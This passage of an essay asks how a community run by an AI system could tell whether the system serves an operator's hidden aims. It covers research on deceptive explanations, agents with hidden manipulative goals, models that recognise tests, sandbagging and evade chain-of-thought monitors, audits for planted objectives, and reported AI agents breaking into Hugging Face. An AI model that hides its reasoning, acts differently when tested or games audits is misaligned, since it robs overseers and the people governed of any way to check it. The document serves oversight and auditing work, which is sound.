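If there is a 50% chance that no log exists, the system at 40% no longer opens its log, because silence makes it look better than the truth would. Members who want to learn something from silence should therefore make "there is no record" hard to believe, for example by requiring a log from the first day. That excuse is already weak in the settlement, because the system publishes reasons and hears appeals, and could hardly do either without records. Dye defended a similar assumption about managers by pointing out that they learn about their firms from reading and drafting budgets.

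A better excuse is that the log contains other people's medical notes and debts. Perhaps 60% of benevolent systems would refuse to open the whole log for that reason, and 90% of captured ones would refuse on some pretext, so a refusal would be only 1.5 times as likely from a captured system as from a benevolent one. Members should then ask for the contract pages alone, with the names removed. If 5% of benevolent systems and 70% of captured ones would refuse that too, a second refusal would be 14 times as likely from a captured system. The operator might also have forbidden disclosure, and then the refusal would be evidence about the operator's aims, not about what the system learned in training. Members should ask who made the decision, and then send the operator the same request in writing.

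An open log can still mislead if it leaves out facts that readers need to interpret it. Gao and Lu (2024) modelled an investor who may find one piece of evidence about a company and then a second that helps interpret the first. The investor always discloses the first piece but may withhold the second. The settlement's system could likewise report that the operator's firms won only three of forty contracts, but omit that these were the three largest.

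Unravelling also depends on proof that nobody can forge. If the system writes the log and nothing outside it confirms the entries, the log is just another unverified claim by the system. Bank statements, contractors' invoices and meters that members can read for themselves are much better evidence.

### Explanations that persuade

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites research showing that people accept decisions more readily, even unfavorable ones, when authorities give explanations they can understand. This tendency would help members judge the system's intentions if honest explanations were more convincing than dishonest ones, but experiments so far give little reason to expect that they are.

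In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 589 people in the United States each rate 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). Participants then received feedback from an AI and could revise their ratings. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false". Others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which the researchers had prompted to complete "This is true because…" or "This is false because…" regardless of whether the statement was true. Each participant got a mixture of honest and deceptive feedback.

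A wrong label alone raised belief in false news headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.3 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.7. Deceptive explanations also moved people 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones did, though the researchers had not registered that comparison in advance. People who did better on a test of careful thinking were not noticeably better protected. Logically invalid explanations were less convincing, so members could look for faulty logic, but a system that argues well could avoid it. The headlines were about distant events, whereas a member who hears a false reason for her own place on the housing list may know enough to object.

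The AI in that experiment had no goal of its own. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the members' problem by giving AI agents hidden aims. The researchers assigned 233 people to either financial decisions, such as what to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Participants worked through three invented scenarios, each with one good option and three harmful ones, and rated the options before and after talking to an agent. A neutral agent tried to help, one manipulative agent had a hidden objective, and another had a hidden objective and a set of psychological tactics.

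In the financial scenarios, people shifted towards a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative agent, against 28% with the neutral one (36% according to the paper's abstract). In the emotional scenarios, the figures were about 42% and 13%. The tactics hardly raised these rates, so a hidden objective was enough to push people towards harmful options.

Most participants found the agent manipulating them helpful. In the financial scenarios, 97.5% found the neutral agent helpful and 86.8% found the plain manipulative agent helpful, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. In the emotional scenarios the ratio was almost exactly 1. If these results carry over, a settlement member who finds the system helpful has learned next to nothing about its aim. Suspicion may be more informative. In the financial scenarios, 13% of people with the plain manipulative agent and 29% of those with the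 agent that used tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being prompted, while nobody with the neutral agent did. More people might have mentioned such signs if the researchers had asked. A system with a hidden aim would be hardest to notice if it used no obvious tricks. In the emotional scenarios, under 10% mentioned an ulterior motive, and the differences between agents could have been chance.

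Current models are also better at persuasion than GPT-3 was. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 8.2 points more than ordinary people did.

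Practising against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters, but slowing the AI down removed its advantage. When it had to write messages of about 50 words and spend a minute and a half on each, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell how much of what a persuader said was false. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

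In another of the experiments, participants could give away some of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift to Save the Children by 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7p. Most of the effects faded, and the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading is less reassuring for members who would talk to their governing system every week.

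There is some evidence that honesty helps a persuader. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), researchers measured language models' prior beliefs on subjective questions and then had the models argue for or against those beliefs. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The researchers take this as preliminary support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but they leave open whether this will hold for highly capable systems. The settlement's appeals chat also lacks the opponent who, in a debate, could refute a lie.

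None of these experiments asked people directly what the AI's aims were. Participants mostly judged whether a headline was true or a proposal sensible, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' study nobody told them whether they were talking to a machine. Members of an AI-run community would know they were, and would have longer to discuss their impressions with each other. But people's unaided impressions of an AI during a conversation look like poor evidence of its aims. Members could use the one measure that worked by requiring the system to answer appeals in fifty words and then taking a day to think. Even so, the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

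### Published statements of aims

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec for its own. Each document describes how the company wants its models to behave, including whose instructions should come first when they conflict. If the settlement's system ran on one of these models, members could read what the developer claimed to be aiming for and hold both the developer and the system to it.

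Such a document is more useful than an assurance when it makes a definite prediction. If it promised that the model would always tell people when it could not discuss something, a member could ask about payments to the operator and see whether the system answered, refused openly or changed the subject. Abiri also recommends stable records of changes to published rules, which would let members check whether the system's conduct changed when its rules did or at another, unannounced time.

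The document is still accurate only to the extent that training made the system follow it, and it leaves out whatever the operator has added. A model that has learned a text thoroughly can recite it whether or not it acts on it, so members should give no weight to the system quoting its own principles.

Abiri considers published principles a credible substitute for reasons when nobody can explain every decision. His concern is legitimacy, which he defines as a widespread belief among the governed that power over them is rightful. He points out that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. Members also have to worry that a captured system with excellent documentation might face no such crisis. He also argues that private rules, however good the procedures around them, lack a link to the community that lives under them. In the settlement, members did not write the developer's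 document and cannot amend it.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps could be better evidence of a system's aims than a later explanation, because the system writes them before the decision and apparently uses them to reach it. A system that favours the operator might say so in these steps and then give members a more presentable reason. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues co-authored a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

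By September 2026, the ability to monitor a model's reasoning was proving fragile. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text.

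OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. That is a fair qualification, but the standard evaluations also showed decreases, according to the model's system card (the developer's report on its testing), quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Those evaluations measure how much incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour its chain of thought contains, and they include conditions in which nobody encourages the model to hide anything. The Stack reported that the card describes the overall decrease as "substantial".

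Astra also behaved better than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests, receiving roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A model can become better behaved and harder to read at the same time, but the improvement is then harder to confirm because some misbehaviour may go unnoticed. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of checking a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought.

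The problem could get worse for reasons unrelated to evasion. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses *looped Transformers*, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the idea further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

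A damning line in the reasoning would still be strong evidence for the settlement's members, but clean reasoning could lose nearly all its value. Suppose a captured system that steers a contract to the operator mentions the operator's interest in its reasoning 60% of the time, and a benevolent system writes something that looks like such a mention 2% of the time. Clean reasoning then favours benevolence by a ratio of 98/40, or about 2.5. If a new captured model mentions the interest only 10% of the time, the ratio falls to 98/90, or about 1.1. Members also may not see the reasoning itself. If the operator shows them a tidied summary, they are again judging an explanation.

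### Questions whose answers members can check

The most useful questions are those that members can settle without taking the system's word for anything. In the settlement they might include these:

- "How much is in the roof fund, and what left it last month?" The bank can send members a statement directly.
- "Who bid for the stair repair, and at what price?" The losing firms know what they offered.
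- "How much water did the operator's office use in August?" Someone can read the meter at the start and end of a month.
- "What would have kept me in my old place on the housing list?" If the answer is another year of waiting, a neighbour who is otherwise in the same position and has waited that extra year should be above her.
- "Which ten repairs will you do next, and in what order?" Members write down the answer and wait.
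- "What working hours do you have on file for me?" The member knows how long she worked.

As with the system's decisions, the answers most worth checking are those where a captured system could gain by lying, so it is better to ask about the fund and the bids than about one person's working hours. Members should also ask for figures and names, which are easier to check than a paragraph of context.

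Members don't have time to check every answer, so they could ask the system twenty questions a month and draw lots afterwards to decide which five answers to check. If one of the twenty answers is false each month, they have a 25% chance of catching it that month and about a 90% chance of catching at least one within eight months. They should draw lots only after the system has answered, because if it knew in advance which five they would check, it could lie in the other fifteen.

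## Having outsiders examine the system

By checking five answers a month, members can learn whether the system lies about bank balances and meter readings, but not what it would do if the operator wanted the north field, because that hasn't happened yet. An *audit*, in which people with more access than ordinary members examine the system, might be able to find out.

### What an examiner can do with access

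An examiner with a copy of the system can present it with the sale of the north field as many times as she likes. She gives the copy an invented file in which the operator bids for the land, then the same file with a stranger's name on the bid. If the copy recommends selling in 70 of 100 runs when the operator bids and in 20 of 100 when the stranger does, she has learned more in an afternoon about capture than members could learn from years of rosters.

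She can also search the training data. Suppose reviewers scored the system's allocations during training and gave higher scores whenever an allocation saved the operator money. The system may have learned to save the operator money, even if nobody intended that. Training data can run to billions of words, so she needs some idea of what to look for.

The model's internals are harder to read. A language model passes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, from one layer to the next. Researchers can train a second program, a *sparse autoencoder*, to break these lists into components, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. If a component for the operator's profits is active while the system reads a member's medical appeal, profit may be influencing the decision. The component might also be active only because the appeal mentions rent, so the examiner would weaken the component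 and see whether the decision changes.

### Looking for aims that researchers planted

Researchers can measure how well audits work only if they already know what the audits should find. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic therefore gave a model a hidden aim and had other people look for it.

The researchers chose an aim that a model might pick up by accident. Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, an AI system that scores answers in place of a human. Reward models have biases, and a chatbot could learn to exploit them. The researchers invented 52 such biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, whether or not it belongs there. They trained the model on made-up documents that described the biases as research findings, and then trained it to exploit all but five of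 them. It also exploited those five, which suggests that it had learned to seek high scores from reward models in general rather than just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to admit this aim when asked.

Four teams who knew nothing about the aim or the training had three days to investigate. Three of them had the training data and the model's *weights*, the numbers that define it. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, roughly as the settlement's members can. The three teams with the data and weights found the aim, and the fourth did not. The successful teams drew on the model's odd behaviour in conversation, sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The made-up documents found in that data explained a good deal.

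This result is encouraging for audits with deep access, but it comes from one model, and only one team worked without that access. The training data also contained documents describing the planted aim. An engineer who gave the settlement's system a secret loyalty would be unlikely to leave such documents there, and the operator might not hand over the data at all.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published, and gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, showed in ordinary conversation, while others, such as a secret loyalty to a country, might show only in particular contexts. The researchers planted each behaviour in some versions with example chats in which the model displayed it, and in others with made-up documents describing it. They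 then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one stronger than the other.

The examiner was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
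|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automated auditing program called Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a method that alters the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that wrote many openings for the model's own replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that had it write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gave it many pieces of plain text to continue | 58.0% |

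The three best methods take the model out of its usual role. A model that has learned to hide something when it answers as an assistant may still give it away when it continues a piece of text or writes a user's next question. (The trick of having it write the user's side came from Marks and colleagues.)

Tools for reading a model's internals helped less than the earlier experiment gave reason to hope. Among models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for behaviours planted through documents, but left it at about 34% for behaviours planted through example chats. The best tool overall found behaviours planted through documents in more than 80% of runs, but hardly helped with those planted through example chats once the stronger concealment training had been applied. A real system would be more likely to acquire a bad aim from examples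 and feedback than from documents about that aim, so the results for example chats seem more relevant to the community's members.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that good evidence did not always lead to a correct guess. The agent sometimes neglected a useful tool, failed to tell the tool's signal from noise, or had the right evidence but drew no conclusion from it. Skilled people with more time might do better. Different methods caught different things. With the Petri summaries, the agent recognised a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone, but it recognised a preoccupation with animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 with chat. An auditor who uses several methods should therefore miss less than one who uses only one.

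All 56 models had something for an auditor to find, so the experiment cannot show how often an auditor would accuse an innocent system. The scoring was also generous, because an agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. If the settlement's auditor gave members ten suspicions, of which at most one was right, the members would still have to find out which one, if any, it was.

### Systems that recognise a test

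An audit works best if the system behaves as it normally does, but a self-serving system may behave differently if it recognises the test.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied training meant to stop models from covertly pursuing their own aims. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the training cut such behaviour from around 13% to 0.4% in models such as OpenAI's o3. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself made the behaviour less frequent, so it may account for some of the improvement. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* concluded that the field was not ready for models that recognise tests and whose reasoning nobody can read.

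*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured the ability directly by showing models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if it saw one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing scores 0.5, and people scored 0.92. There is little reason to think that newer models are worse at this.

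An examiner is less likely to catch a self-serving system when it recognises that it is being audited. Suppose she would catch it in 75% of the audits it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. If it recognises 60% of audits, she catches it in 0.75 × 0.4, or 30%, of all audits. A benevolent system behaves the same way whether or not it recognises the audit, so its results don't change.

Examiners can make tests harder for the system to recognize. In the settlement, they could build tests from real appeals with the names changed, since an invented emergency involving a large sum of money and an unlocked door is easy to recognize as a test. If they have access to the system's internals, they could also try to weaken whatever component represents "this is a test" and see whether the system behaves worse.

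It also helps if the developer never sees the questions, because then it can't train the model to answer them well. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI, an auditing research institute, in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons not to rely on examining the finished model shortly before release. One is that the model may recognise that it is being tested. Another is that serious misbehaviour can happen earlier, while the developer is still training the model and using it internally. Some risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover everything the model does.

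Even a system that never recognises a test may behave differently in a situation that nobody tested. One that passed every test on housing decisions, for example, might still respond unexpectedly to a flood. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, says it is very hard to make sure results apply much beyond the settings of the test.

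### What a clean report is worth

Suppose members think there is a 20% chance that their system is self-serving and an 80% chance that it is benevolent. Suppose also that the auditor catches a self-serving system 75% of the time and wrongly accuses a benevolent one 5% of the time. Among 1,000 communities like this one, 200 would have self-serving systems, and 50 of those would pass the audit. Of the 800 benevolent systems, 760 would pass. So 50 of the 810 systems that passed, or about 6%, would be self-serving.

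In general, if *p* is the prior probability that the system is self-serving, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the probability after a clean report is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

| Detection rate | After a clean report | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6% | 79% |
| 30% | 16% | 60% |

If the system recognises 60% of its audits, the detection rate falls to 30%. A clean report then lowers members' estimate of the probability that the system is self-serving only from 20% to 16%, which is a small change for an expensive examination. An alarm would still be strong evidence, because a self-serving system is six times as likely as a benevolent one to set it off.

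These rates are invented. The success of three teams out of four doesn't give a detection rate, because the experiment tested only one planted aim and gave the teams different access. The AuditBench agent's 35.5% with ordinary chat is a measured rate, but it describes a small AI model that was allowed ten guesses. Members should ask any auditor how often it has found aims planted by others, and how often it has raised an alarm about models with nothing to find. If the auditor can't answer the second question, its alarms are also hard to interpret.

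The calculation also assumes that all self-serving systems are equally easy to catch, but careful ones are more likely to pass and would presumably do the most damage later.

### Who chooses and pays the examiner

An auditor also has interests. If the operator hires her, she may want the operator to hire her again.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants and, for two years, assigned their auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also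 earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old arrangement regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. They were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit under the new arrangement. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on auditors to understate their emissions.

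The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how their work was checked all at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. Community members who copied only the central fund for paying auditors might get less of the benefit. It is also much easier to re-measure pollution than a system's intentions.

Suppose there is an even chance that the settlement's auditor reports "clean" whatever she finds, and that otherwise she is honest and flags 75% of self-serving systems and 5% of benevolent ones. Of the 200 self-serving systems in 1,000 settlements, 100 get a dishonest auditor and all pass, while 25 of the other 100 pass. Of the 800 benevolent systems, 780 pass. The probability that a system with a clean report is self-serving is now 125/905, or about 14%, instead of 6%. An alarm is still equally strong evidence, because a dishonest auditor of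 this kind never raises one.

Asking her to repeat the audit would not help much. If her errors were independent from one audit to the next, a second clean report would lower the probability only to about 12%, since a dishonest auditor passes everything twice. A clean report from a second auditor, whose honesty did not depend on the first one's, would lower it to about 9%. (That is a little optimistic, because two honest auditors with the same tools would tend to miss the same things.)

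In the settlement, members and the operator could agree on a list of auditors and draw one by lot. The fee would have to be held in an account that the governing system cannot access, because the system spends the common budget and would otherwise be paying its own auditor.

Planted aims could serve as the repeat measurements. Someone other than the operator would give the auditor several models, one of which had an aim planted by a third party, without telling her which one. If she reported that she had found nothing wrong with any of them, members would know that she was either dishonest or not skilled enough, and the difference would matter little to them.

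### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies that develop the largest models have begun to admit outside examiners, and the terms help show how independent such examiners can be. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

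Such evaluators could tell the settlement's members something about the aims a model learned in training. They would not examine the instructions the operator added later, so members would still need their own auditor.

Both companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had started receiving employee-like access. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

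OpenAI named four organisations a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and some of the restrictions on them are as follows:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, over four months, look for signs that models work covertly against their developers and ask whether OpenAI would notice | Substantive talks only with employees OpenAI has approved, unless OpenAI is brought in |
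| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks, from early December, on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyses the internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

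This access is real but falls short of Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and conversations with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. But *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also has to approve each person Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

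Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks employees are valuable because they tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

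Employees may hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, apparently over how they shared information in an outside collaboration. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the firings could discourage their former colleagues from talking, whether or not they were justified. He welcomes OpenAI's four pilots but notes that none of them checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

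Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only Transluce's computing and equipment. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no pay for its evaluations, although companies give it access to and free use of their models.

Accenture's position is closer to that of the auditors in Gujarat. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and the two already run a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine. Goodfire has a different kind of tie to OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion and was turned down.

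Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on evaluators, because they need access to do their work and the company can decline to renew it. A nonprofit that takes no fee may still hesitate to publish a paragraph that could end a collaboration it has spent years building.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking, as late as 5 October, strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Both companies disputed this at least in part. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not approve the full text.

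Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

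OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay is reasonable for a security hole, but it means community members may read a report on a model that has since changed.

METR's November study of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up was separate from the embedded programme, and METR had unusually good access to internal data. Yet some of the findings that most shaped its conclusions about risk were redacted from the published version, according to METR's statement in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is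 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reasons may be good, but readers have to trust METR for some of its conclusions, and how far they can do so depends on how independent METR is.

As a partial solution, Transluce will give its complete findings, including whatever the public version leaves out, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The settlement could similarly choose two or three members by lot to read the full report, after promising confidentiality, and tell the others whether the public version was fair.

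Outside evaluators need time as well as independence. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they passed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one of them described as often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. An auditor reviewing a few years of a settlement's decisions would probably have to do the same, and members should ask which model she used. If it was the model under examination or a closely related one, it might have the same blind spots.

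Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific claims by the developer and then report publicly. In the settlement, one such claim might be "the system gives no weight to who owns a bidder", which an examiner can test by changing the owner's name.

So far, the programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary. MINT Research reports that an Illinois law will require developers with revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. These audits will check compliance, so they need not cover a model's aims in much detail. Developers can also still choose auditors they like, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

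### Checking that the examined model is the one in charge

An audit is useful to members only if it covers the model that governs them. The settlement's operator could show the auditor a well-behaved model and then run a cheaper or more obedient one. The operator could also run the audited model but instruct it to favor the operator's own contractors, so members need to check both which model is running and what instructions it has been given.

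One method is to compare outputs. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin sent the same prompts to two models several times and tested whether the answers could plausibly have come from the same one. They needed a measure of similarity between two answers, and a simple one that compares the text character by character worked well. With *S* as the average similarity, the difference between model A and model B is

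S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

If A and B are the same model, answers from A are as similar to answers from B as they are to each other, and the result is close to zero. If answers from the same model have an average similarity of 0.60 and answers from different models average 0.45, the result is 0.30. The test then estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. The researchers tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them gave answers that did not match the models Meta had released. These mismatches don't prove bad intentions, because a company can change a model's answers slightly by compressing it to save money.

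The comparison costs little more than the queries themselves, but it needs a trustworthy copy of the audited model, which the auditor could keep. Its main weakness is that it can miss a model the operator swaps in only occasionally. If another model made one decision in a thousand, 500 random samples would have about a 39% chance of including any of its answers, and one odd answer would not be enough to fail the test. An operator who used the second model only for land sales would almost certainly pass.

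*Hardware attestation* checks the machine instead. A chip in the server calculates a digital fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. The fingerprint can cover the model and the operator's instructions, so that changing either one changes the fingerprint. Members would compare it with the one in the auditor's report. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, the protected mode this requires slowed most language model queries by less than 10%, so the running cost is modest for an operator that already has suitable hardware.

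Members still have to trust the chip, and the operator may own the building it is in. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server places a device between its processor and its memory, extracts secret keys and uses them to forge attestations. The parts for the device cost less than $1,000. Members would be safer if the server were in a data centre that the operator could not enter, although they would then have to trust whoever ran the data centre.

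A *cryptographic proof* can show which model made a decision without relying on the chip. The operator publishes a commitment, which is a kind of sealed fingerprint of the audited model. For each decision, the operator then produces a mathematical proof that this model gave this output for this input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model, and forging one should be practically impossible.

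Such proofs are slow to produce. zkLLM, a system that Haochen Sun and colleagues published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). If the settlement's system were that small and made 40 decisions a day, proving them all would take up to ten hours of computing. Today's leading models are probably many times larger, and a model that reasons at length before it answers needs far more computation for each decision. Faster methods have appeared since, but for now it seems more realistic to ask for proofs of decisions about evictions and land sales than of every reply in the appeals chat.

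A proof also doesn't show whether the input was true. The audited model could recommend an eviction because the operator had entered three months of invented arrears, and the proof would still be valid. The member who had paid her rent is the person best placed to notice the false entry, but she would need to see the input as well as the proof.

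## Pooling what members know

A member who finds three months of arrears on her file that she doesn't owe knows the file is wrong, but not whether somebody mistyped a number or the same thing has happened to everyone whose flat the operator wants back. Her neighbours might be able to tell her, though each of them has also seen only their own file.

Most of what members experience would be the same whatever the system's aims were, so only a few members are likely to have useful evidence. Perhaps ten of the settlement's 200 members have had a dispute in which the right answer would have cost the operator money. Those ten have nearly all the members' evidence about capture, and they may never have mentioned it to one another.

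### Horizon and the subpostmasters

Around September 1999, the Post Office, a state-owned British company, began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The subpostmasters who ran branches under contract had to use it. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster pay it.

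Some of these shortfalls did not exist. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that employees of Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, knew before the launch that it could show illusory losses and gains. It also found that, for as long as the first version was in use, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon's data.

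*First Witness Statement of Alan Bates* (2024) describes how little one subpostmaster could find out alone. In December 2000, two months after Horizon arrived at Bates's branch in north Wales, it showed a discrepancy of more than £6,000. He printed reports on till rolls many metres long and traced about £5,000 to deposits that Horizon had entered twice. He could not trace the rest, because Horizon gave him no way to search the data. He and his assistants called the helpline 507 times in under four years, and 85 of those calls were about Horizon and balancing the accounts.

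Subpostmasters heard different things about whether others had the same trouble. In *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"*, the first of two main rulings in the subpostmasters' case against the Post Office, Fraser (2019) reported that many believed the company had told them they were the only ones, without making a finding there on whether it had. The local secretary of the National Federation of SubPostmasters told Bates that many others had similar problems. In March 2002, the Post Office wrote off his remaining loss. It gave no reason, but it explained the delay by the need for "a consistent response to all such cases". The company evidently knew of other disputes when Bates had only the till rolls from his own branch.

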